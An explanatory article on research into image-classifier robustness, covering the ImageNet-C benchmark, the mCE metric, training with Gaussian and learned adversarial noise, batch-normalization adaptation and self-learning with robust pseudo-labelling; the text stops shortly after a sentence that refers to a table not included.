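# Wieland Brendel's work on robustness to image corruptions and distribution shift

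## ImageNet-C and what was believed about image corruptions before 2020

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. The best classifiers of the 2010s were neural networks, and researchers usually tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. These networks came close to human accuracy on clean photographs, but their accuracy fell much faster than a person's when researchers added some grain, blur or fog. Research on corruption robustness tries to explain and close that gap.

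Wieland Brendel leads the Robust Machine Learning group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, according to the Tübingen AI Center's staff page, and the institute lists him as a fellow since September 2023. He was a joint senior author of two papers on robustness to image corruptions and distribution shift, whose first authors include Evgenia Rusak and Steffen Schneider. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), earlier titled *Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions by playing the Game of Noise*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues trained classifiers on tuned noise. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021, final version 2022), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues adapted already trained classifiers to unlabelled test images. According to the self-learning paper's contribution statement, Brendel offered suggestions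 when Rusak and Schneider conceived the project, supported Schneider's large-scale experiments, advised on a new test set and wrote the first draft with them. Rusak and Schneider ran most of the experiments.

### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Most robustness research before 2020 dealt with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, that an attacker computes to make a particular network get that image wrong. Common corruptions such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG artefacts are not designed to cause errors in a particular network, and they leave the image's content recognisable.

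Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, whether any change within a small size limit can fool the network. Corruption robustness is the average share of images the network still classifies correctly across a range of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) drew this distinction in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* and built the benchmark that both of Brendel's papers use.

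The 2020 paper argues that for many applications the average matters more. A self-driving car should not change its behaviour in hail or a sandstorm, or because a few pixels in its camera have failed, and a filter for explicit images should cope with odd compression artefacts. The self-learning paper adds the example of a hospital vision system that may have to read images from a different scanner than the one that produced its training data. The developers may not know in advance which scanner that will be, and rules may forbid hospitals from pooling their images to retrain the system. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between training data and data in use, and common corruptions are the kind of shift easiest to produce in a laboratory. The evidence in both papers comes from artificial corruptions, and how far it applies to scanners and sandstorms is a separate question.

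### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which classifiers do not train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

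Each of ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the ImageNet validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption varies from picture to picture, so every foggy image has its own fog. Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) let researchers tune their methods without using the test set. The protocol discourages training on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. It allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, but the distinction is blurry in practice because uniform noise resembles Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions.

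Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

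and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of $CE_c^{f}$ over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

The percent sign invites a misreading. Take a benchmark with only two corruptions and these invented error rates:

| Corruption | Classifier's errors, severity 1 to 5 (%) | AlexNet's errors (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
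| Fog | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 (sum 150) | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 (sum 300) | 50 |
| Noise | 40, 50, 65, 75, 90 (sum 320) | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 (sum 400) | 80 |

The mCE is 65, whereas the classifier's average error rate is 47% (30% on the foggy images and 64% on the noisy ones). An mCE of 65 means that, averaged over the corruptions, the classifier makes about 65% as many mistakes as AlexNet. A network worse than AlexNet can score above 100. SqueezeNet, a small network that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, scores 104.4. Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions unequally. If the invented classifier improved by ten percentage points at every severity of fog, its corruption error for fog would fall by almost 17 points. The same improvement on noise would lower its corruption error for noise by 12.5 points, because AlexNet makes more mistakes on noisy images.

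Most of the results in the two papers start from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With ordinary training on ImageNet, it correctly classifies 76.1% of the clean validation images and 39.2% of ImageNet-C. Its mCE of 76.7 is consistent with its overall error rate on the corrupted images, 60.8%, which is about 77% of AlexNet's 78.9%. The difficulty varies a lot between corruptions. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changes, but 89% as many when the image looks as if it were behind frosted glass.

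Better architectures had improved accuracy on corrupted images mainly by improving accuracy on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich did not take the 76.7 as a sign that newer networks had become more robust. AlexNet classifies about 56.5% of clean images correctly and 21.1% of corrupted ones, a drop of some 35 points. ResNet-50 starts from a higher accuracy and drops about 37 points. To measure this drop, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a second score, relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that score, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

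### Batch normalization, and two ways to test a network

ResNet-50 contains many batch normalization layers, and these turn out to matter a good deal under corruption. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced them to make training faster. A network learns from small batches of images at a time. For each channel of the network (one feature detector applied across the whole image), the layer takes all of that channel's activations in the current batch, computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and rescales every activation $x$:

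$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other weights, and they let it undo the normalization where that would help.

During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a finished network's output for an image to depend on that image alone, so after training they replaced the batch values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with fixed values estimated from the training data. The layer then applies the same linear rescaling to every image.

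Fixed values work well as long as new images resemble the training images. Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on the training set, and fog raises its mean to 5. The layer still subtracts 2, so the next part of the network receives values centred on 3, although it was trained on values centred on 0. An obvious fix is to recompute the mean and variance from the foggy images, and researchers adopted this approach from 2020 onwards.

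That repair needs more than one image, and it changes what a benchmark score means. In the usual ImageNet-C test, which the self-learning paper calls the *ad-hoc* scenario, the network is fixed before testing and classifies each corrupted image separately, without learning from it. This is the right test for a system whose conditions vary widely and unpredictably, with fog in one picture and a scratched lens in the next. In an adaptive test, the network receives a batch of unlabelled images that share a corruption, and may adjust to them before or while classifying them. This suits systematic, lasting shifts, such as new lighting around a factory camera or the new scanner at the hospital.

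Unsupervised domain adaptation, a separate field, had long adapted networks by training them jointly on labelled images from the old setting and unlabelled images from the new one. But the field mostly used smaller datasets, and its methods need the original training data, which the user of a finished network may not have. Rusak and colleagues place their 2022 work between the two traditions because their network adapts to the new images without using the old ones again.

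Rankings that mix mCE scores from fixed and adapted networks should label which are which. ImageNet-C favors adaptation because it has 50,000 images for each corruption at each severity, and a network that has adapted to a batch of them is no longer being tested on an unfamiliar corruption.

### Noise training before 2020

Training on noisy images is the natural thing to try when a classifier fails on them. By 2019 several groups had done so, with discouraging results.

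The starkest result came from Tübingen, where Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues compared three standard networks with human observers on twelve kinds of distortion in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 broad categories such as dog, car or chair. They matched the networks on changes of colour and beat them on everything else, by a wide margin for noise and blur. The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images, one distortion per network. Each network outperformed the human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but this rarely helped with other distortions and sometimes made performance on them worse. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Yet a network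 trained on either was close to guessing on the other.

Training on a variety of distortions did not help with unseen noise either. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on everything they had trained on, but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets more than 70%. The researchers concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, and that nobody can train on all of them because the possible distortions are endless.

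That is strong evidence about the noise they used, but that noise was heavy. At the strength tested, even the network trained on ordinary colour photographs was near chance on both kinds of noise. The images with uniform noise had also been converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast. The results left open whether milder noise would teach a network something more general, and the 2020 paper would pursue the question of noise strength.

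In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained Inception v3, another convolutional network, with weaker Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varied at random between 0 and 0.4. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6% on eleven ImageNet-C corruptions, excluding Gaussian noise and three corruptions they could not run. Most of that gain came from the two other kinds of noise, shot and impulse, where accuracy rose by more than 28 points. The average gain over the remaining nine corruptions was about 3 points, and accuracy fell on two of them, from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast.

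Even the gains on noise depended on how the images were stored. Ford and colleagues had applied the corruptions in memory, whereas the public ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files. On those files, the network trained on Gaussian noise beat the ordinary one by only 3 to 5 points on each kind of noise. For the most severe Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the images. The 2020 paper reports its scores on the compressed files, which are the harder test.

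Ford and colleagues had a larger aim than a better training recipe. They argued that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are the same phenomenon. Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. If such a classifier misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

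$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, $d$ is about 0.23. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, yet it determines how far a typical noisy image lies from the clean one. For the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 3,072 pixel values each, that distance is about 5.54. A 1% error rate on random changes of size 5.54 thus guarantees an error more than twenty times closer. Real networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured several of them, most test images fell near the line that the formula predicts.

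If that is right, making a network robust to adversarial perturbations should also help it with noise, and perhaps with other corruptions. The standard method, adversarial training, trains the network on perturbations computed to fool it. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, especially under blur, but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change. Their theory covers Gaussian noise, and they conceded that the relationship is more complicated for other corruptions.

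Other groups' results were mixed, as Rusak and colleagues noted in their 2020 review of the dispute. Hendrycks and Dietterich had seen gains on a reduced version of ImageNet from a defence called adversarial logit pairing, but later work showed that this defence does not make networks more robust to adversarial attack, so their result is weak evidence of a link between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with elastic distortion and JPEG artefacts on 100 ImageNet classes. Engstrom and colleagues found that it did not help with rotated or shifted images, and Tramèr and Boneh proved for a simple classification task that robustness to one type of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. These groups used different defences and datasets, and many of the datasets were small. Ford and colleagues had wanted to test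 adversarial training on full ImageNet but could not, because nobody had yet released a robust ImageNet model.

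## 2020: training on Gaussian and learned noise

Rusak and colleagues trained an image classifier against a small network that generates noise, a contest they called the "Game of Noise" in the title of their January 2020 preprint. They dropped the phrase when they published the paper later that year at ECCV, a computer vision conference. The new title, which describes "a simple way" to robustness, fits the results better because ordinary Gaussian noise of the right strength produced most of the improvement.

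### Gaussian noise at the right strength

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had finished its ordinary training on ImageNet and trained it further, a step known as fine-tuning. They left half the images in each batch clean. To every pixel value of the other half they added a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then clipped the result to the valid range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). On the noisy half, the training minimizes

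$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ an image, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the noise. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Fine-tuning ran for 30 to 90 passes through the data, starting from the low learning rate at which the original training had ended. Training from scratch with noise gave worse results.

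The most important setting was $\sigma$. Accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked when training used a value near 0.5, which is stronger than the benchmark's own Gaussian noise (0.08 to 0.38). A network trained on exactly the benchmark's five levels classified 67% of the images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with 58% for the network trained at 0.5, but it did worse on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, with 45.2% compared with 47.1%.

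The authors chose $\sigma = 0.5$ using scores on the test corruptions themselves, although ImageNet-C sets aside four others for tuning, so the result probably overstates robustness slightly. The bias is unlikely to be large, because they considered only nine values of $\sigma$ and roughly the same value worked best on MNIST-C, a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits.

Rusak and colleagues attributed the disappointing results of earlier noise training mainly to the strength of the noise. They argued that Geirhos and colleagues had used so much that the networks overfitted to it, while Ford and colleagues had used too little to make the images differ much from clean ones. But Ford's recipe also differed in adding noise to every training image, varying its strength at random and training from scratch. When Rusak's group applied its own recipe to the same architecture, Inception v3, with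 $\sigma$ fixed at 0.4 (the top of Ford's range), accuracy on the compressed ImageNet-C files rose from 41.6% to 49.5%. Ford's network had improved from 38.8% to 42.7%. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 0.5 in Rusak's recipe added only 0.7 points.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) isolated one of these other differences, whether some images in each batch are left clean. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 100 ImageNet classes and tuned the noise strength separately for each recipe. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 46.7% with noise on every training image, and 55.2% with noise on half of them. On that dataset, even noise of tuned strength improved accuracy only when the batch also contained clean images.

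Their explanation is that Gaussian noise in a space with many dimensions $d$ almost always has nearly the same length, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If a network trains only on noisy images, those images are therefore all about the same distance from the clean ones, and the training doesn't ensure that the network performs well at smaller distances. On CIFAR-10, Kireev's group found that such a network's loss was lowest near the noise level used in training and higher for both weaker and stronger noise.

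The benefit of training on Gaussian noise varied by corruption. At $\sigma = 0.5$, ResNet-50 gained 29 to 33 points on the three noise corruptions, 11 on frosted glass, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression, all of which spoil fine detail. It gained nothing on contrast or brightness, and lost about two points on fog.

### Learning the worst noise

Gaussian noise is only one way to disturb pixels independently of each other. Adversarial Noise Training (ANT) searches for the noise distribution that does the classifier most harm, and trains the classifier on it:

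$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the noise generator's weights and $p_\phi$ the distribution of its noise. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's average loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Standard adversarial training has the same min-max form, but its inner step computes a separate perturbation for every image. ANT's generator receives no image, so it can learn only noise that is harmful on average.

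The generator takes Gaussian noise of the same size as the image and passes it through four convolutional layers with 1x1 kernels. A 1x1 kernel computes each output pixel only from the same pixel of the input, so the noise at different pixels stays independent. A shortcut carries the input directly to the output, and the layers begin with very small weights, so the generator produces Gaussian noise at first and departs from it as training proceeds.

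Without a limit, the generator could raise the loss most easily by making the noise stronger. ANT therefore rescales every sample so that its norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, equals a fixed value $\epsilon$. ANT sets $\epsilon$ to 135, the average norm of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ after clipping. The generator can still change the shape of the noise distribution, but not the overall strength of the noise.

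Two more techniques keep the training from cycling. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% of the images get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from saved earlier versions, which keeps the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Three times per pass through the data, the authors also pause to train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier. The new generator replaces the old one in case the old one had got stuck. The authors call these restarts crucial but report no score without them.

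Without replay, ANT's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, slightly below the 49.4% from training on plain Gaussian noise. Most of ANT's improvement over Gaussian noise thus seems to depend on the variety of noise that replay provides, and training only on the current worst noise is not enough.

Another ablation changed the depth of the generator. The standard version has four layers and 983 parameters. A single-layer version has 12 parameters and can only mix, rescale and shift Gaussian values, which leaves them Gaussian. As one would expect, ANT with this generator scored 49.5%, about the same as tuned Gaussian noise. Two layers were enough to reach 50.8%.

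The original method, ANT1x1, generates noise independently for each pixel, so it cannot imitate snowflakes or streaks of rain. The variant ANT3x3 gives one layer of the generator 3x3 kernels, which let neighbouring pixels vary together. Because this generator can produce a wider range of damaging noise, the authors cut the norm of the noise from 135 to 70. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, but average accuracy over all corruptions was slightly lower than with ANT1x1.

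### How much noise each network withstands

To measure resistance to noise directly, Rusak's group drew a random noise pattern for each test image and increased its strength until the network misclassified the image. The score is the median norm of the noise at that point, taken over the test set. For learned noise, they trained new noise generators against each finished network.

The figures in brackets in the table show the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring clipping. Each is the norm divided by about 388, the square root of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in an input image. A norm of 39, for example, corresponds to a typical change of about 0.1.

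| Training of ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise needed | Learned noise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 (0.10) | 15.7 (0.04) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 (0.19) | 31.8 (0.08) |
| Gaussian noise, five levels | 130.1 (0.34) | 24.0 (0.06) |
| ANT1x1 | 136.7 (0.35) | 95.4 (0.25) |

Learned noise can be less than half as strong as Gaussian noise and still fool the ordinary network. After ANT, learned noise has to be six times stronger than before to fool the network. Training on five levels of Gaussian noise gives almost the same protection against Gaussian noise as ANT but very little against learned noise. ANT is clearly the better defence against independent pixel noise in general, but that advantage may not carry over to blur, weather and compression.

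### What the learned noise adds on ImageNet-C

The paper compares noise training with two other ways of altering the training images. Stylized training, from an earlier paper Brendel co-wrote, repaints photographs in the style of artworks, so a network has to rely more on shape than on texture. *AugMix* (2019) applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colour levels, and blends the results. All the networks below are ResNet-50s, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

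| Training | Clean images | All of ImageNet-C | Without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT1x1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT3x3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Stylized images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| ANT3x3 and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Threefold greater resistance to learned noise improves results on other corruptions very little. On the non-noise corruptions, training with Gaussian noise scores 4.8 points higher than ordinary training. ANT1x1 scores another 0.6 points higher, while ANT3x3 scores slightly lower than Gaussian noise. On MNIST-C, Gaussian noise and ANT1x1 tie at 92.4%.

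The best network in the table combines ANT3x3 with stylized images, but the learned noise improved on plain Gaussian noise only for the noise corruptions. The preprint's appendix has a row, missing from the ECCV supplement, for a network that Rusak and colleagues trained with stylized images and Gaussian noise. Averaging the rounded scores for the 12 non-noise corruptions gives 50.5% for both networks.

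The same network leads AugMix by only 0.2 points outside the noise corruptions. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so this lead could easily be chance. The network is also less accurate on clean images, at 74.1% against AugMix's 77.5%. AugMix is ahead by 8 points on motion blur and 12 on zoom blur, while ANT3x3 with stylized images is ahead by 8 points each on snow, frost and fog. In 2020, the better choice between them therefore depended on which of these corruptions were likely to occur.

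With the noise corruptions included, the lead is larger, at 4.3 points. That lead should count for less if training on noise has made these corruptions familiar to the network.

### Adversarial training on full ImageNet

By 2020 other groups had released adversarially trained ImageNet networks, so Rusak's group could run the test that Ford's group had wanted. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell most on fog, from 45.8% to 5.8%, and on contrast, from 39.1% to 7.8%. It also fell on Gaussian noise, from 29.3% to 20.5%, even though the link to adversarial robustness ought to be closest there. It rose on frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression.

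Part of this is a general loss of accuracy, because the adversarially trained network classified only 60.5% of clean images correctly. Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had used ready-made networks without adjusting the size of the perturbations in training. On CIFAR-10, reducing the largest allowed change per pixel value from the usual 8/255 to 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images from 73.8% to 82.7%, compared with about 75% for ordinary training. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best setting reached 48.4%, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training. So adversarial training at the usual strength harms robustness to corruptions, and a much milder version helps, but on ImageNet images it helps far less than adding noise to half the batch.

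Training on noise did improve robustness to adversarial attacks. Against an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 18.1% accuracy, the network trained on Gaussian noise 28.1%, ANT1x1 28.6% and the adversarially trained network 58.5%. This attack is very weak, since 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Rusak and colleagues ran the test only to check that noise training had not reduced adversarial robustness.

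### Do augmentations succeed by resembling the test?

Training on altered copies of images is called data augmentation, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant direction in work on corruption robustness. The worry is that an augmentation can score well because it resembles a test corruption, even if the two are not identical.

To guard against overlap between training and test corruptions, Rusak and colleagues reported every score with and without the noise corruptions and put scores in brackets where a training corruption was also in the test. They also trained one network on speckle noise, one of the corruptions set aside for tuning. It reached 46.4% on ImageNet-C and 44.5% without the noise corruptions. They raised the same concern about AugMix. Its developers had removed the operations that overlapped with ImageNet-C, but one of the remaining operations, posterizing,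 produces images that look much like heavy JPEG compression. The workshop version, *Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, put AugMix's scores in brackets for this reason, but the ECCV version did not.

ANT3x3's scores have no brackets because, the preprint argues, its correlated noise is different enough from the test noise. Yet ANT3x3 scores 64 to 65% on the three noise corruptions, almost the same as ANT1x1, whose scores are in brackets. The score without the noise corruptions is safer to rely on for both.

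Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned the worry into a measurement. They described each alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

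where $A$ is a large sample of alterations from the scheme and $c$ ranges over instances of the corruption. They took the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples in training to cope with a corruption. Across 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

They then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, but about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. ANT3x3 had reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 48.8%, a gain of 9.3 points. On the new corruptions, the error fell from 57.7% to 53.9%, a gain of only 3.8 points. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from one corruption, blue sample noise, where the error fell by 33 points. The average gain over the other nine was about 0.6 points, and ANT3x3 did worse than ordinary training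 on six of the ten.

This is serious evidence against generalizing the 2020 results to other corruptions, although the ANT network was pretrained with different settings from the baseline, so small differences are unreliable. Dropping the three noise corruptions from ImageNet-C does not fully remove noise-like corruptions from the test. Mintun and colleagues found that frosted glass behaves more like noise than like blur for several augmentations, probably because it shuffles pixels at random, and it was among the corruptions on which noise training helped most. AugMix's gain also shrank on the new corruptions, but by less, from 8.9 points to 5.3. Networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no similar decline.

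Noise training also had mixed results on natural changes to images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its error was 62.1%, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training and 58.9% for AugMix. When networks trained on North American shopfronts classified French ones, training with speckle noise raised the error slightly, from 56.7% to 57.4%. AugMix lowered it by only about one percentage point.

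The same paper introduced DeepAugment, an augmentation with much more varied results than noise. It passes each training image through a network built for compressing or enlarging pictures, and randomly damages that network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output is still recognisable but distorted in ways that nobody designed individually. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues report an mCE (lower is better) of 60.7 for ANT3x3 with stylized images, 60.4 for DeepAugment alone, and 53.6 for DeepAugment plus AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues published this last combination in June 2020, about five months after the "Game of Noise" preprint.

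## 2020 to 2022: adapting a trained model to unlabelled images

In another 2020 paper, with Brendel again a joint senior author, Schneider and colleagues adjusted already trained networks to the corrupted images themselves, rather than preparing them in advance as noise training does. They argued that ImageNet-C understates robustness in many applications because it does not let a network adjust, even when thousands of images share the same corruption. They therefore proposed reporting two more scores beside the usual one, letting the network adjust to either 8 or all 50,000 unlabelled images with the same corruption before classifying them.

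### New means and variances

The adjustment itself is small. A batch normalization layer rescales activations by a mean and variance stored from training. Schneider and colleagues mixed the stored values with values measured on the test images:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2 + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from the training data, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ from $n$ test images. The stored training values are weighted as though they came from $N$ images. With $N = 0$ the layer uses only the test images' values, and with a very large $N$ it behaves as in the ordinary test. In the earlier example, the channel's mean was 2 in training and is 5 in fog. With $N = 16$, the layer subtracts a mean of about 2.2 when $n$ is one foggy image and 3.5 when $n$ is sixteen.

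Even one image, which supplies many activations per channel, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. With eight images the mCE fell to 65.0, and with 16 to 32 it was close to its final value of 62.2. The stored values matter most when there are few test images. Without them ($N = 0$), the network needed about eight images to match its unadapted score.

After adaptation, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 62.2 and classifies 50.7% of ImageNet-C correctly, almost as much as ANT1x1 does without adaptation (51.1%). The benefits of noise training and adaptation seem to overlap. Adaptation lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 by 14.5 points and that of the AugMix network by 14.3, but that of ANT3x3 by only 9.8, from 63.4 to 53.6. The AugMix network had a higher mCE than ANT3x3 before adaptation and a lower one afterwards, at 51.0.

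Rescaling helped all 25 architectures that Schneider and colleagues tried, typically by about 10 points. They concluded that the features a network relies on mostly survive corruptions such as fog, and that the network fails because its later layers receive those features at the wrong scale. If the corruption had destroyed the features, rescaling would not have helped.

This repair works only if the images in a batch have the same kind of shift. When the researchers shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, using new statistics lowered ResNet-50's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two versions of the network without batch normalization had error rates of about 57% on the same mixture.

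New statistics also did not help a ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Its mCE was 51.7 before and 51.6 after, and a still larger version got worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3. Brendel and his co-authors suggest that training on so many images had already removed the differences in mean and variance. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 almost always gets wrong, the error stayed above 99%, probably because the features themselves are at fault.

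### Learning from the network's own predictions

Self-learning goes a step further by training the network on the test images, using its own predictions as labels. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of doing this in *Adapting ImageNet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, which they later renamed *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*.

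In pseudo-labelling, a teacher network supplies labels and a student network learns from them. Both start as copies of the same trained classifier. Write $F_j(x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to class $j$ on image $x$, and $f_j(x)$ for the student's probability. Hard pseudo-labelling treats the teacher's top class $\tilde y$ as the correct answer, while soft pseudo-labelling keeps all of the teacher's probabilities:

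$$\ell_{\text{hard}} = -\log f_{\tilde y}(x), \qquad \ell_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_j F_j(x)\log f_j(x)$$

Entropy minimization uses one network for both roles:

$$\ell_{\text{ENT}} = -\sum_j f_j(x)\log f_j(x)$$

This quantity, the entropy, is largest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes and zero when it puts all the probability on one class. Minimizing the entropy makes the predictions more confident.

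More confidence does not obviously bring more accuracy, because with a single image the network could put all its probability on its first guess, right or wrong. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) brought entropy minimization to ImageNet-C in *Tent*. They pointed out that confident predictions are more often correct and that corruption raises the entropy of predictions. TENT changes only parameters that all the images in a batch share, so it cannot sharpen each prediction separately. Presumably an adjustment that suits the many images the network already gets right also helps with the uncertain ones.

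Some pseudo-labels will always be wrong. Even the strongest network in the 2022 paper, EfficientNet-L2, misclassified 18.8% of the held-out corrupted images before adaptation. The hard pseudo-labelling loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so a wrong label to which the student gives little probability can have a large effect. For robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), Rusak and colleagues replaced it with a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu had developed in 2018 for mislabelled training data:

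$$\ell_{\text{RPL}} = \frac{1 - f_{\tilde y}(x)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - f_{\tilde y}(x)$, which never exceeds 1. The main results use $q = 0.8$, which gives the values below. The "pull" is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the pseudo-label's raw score, which the network computes before converting scores into probabilities.

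| Student's probability for the pseudo-label | Cross-entropy loss | RPL loss | Cross-entropy pull | RPL pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The image the model is unsure about has nine times as much influence as the one it is confident about under cross-entropy, but only about one and a half times as much under RPL. The influence of the confidently classified image hardly changes. The exact value of $q$ matters little. ResNet-50's mCE on the held-out corruptions varied only from 49.5 to 49.1 between $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$.

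### What to update, and how often

For the 2022 paper, Rusak and colleagues tried different learning rates, numbers of passes through the images and sets of parameters on the four corruptions that ImageNet-C reserves for tuning, then used the best settings in the other tests. For ResNet-50, they chose batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001, with five passes for RPL and one for entropy minimization.

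The choice of parameters made a large difference. The adapted networks in the table all use RPL at that learning rate, with means and variances from the test images.

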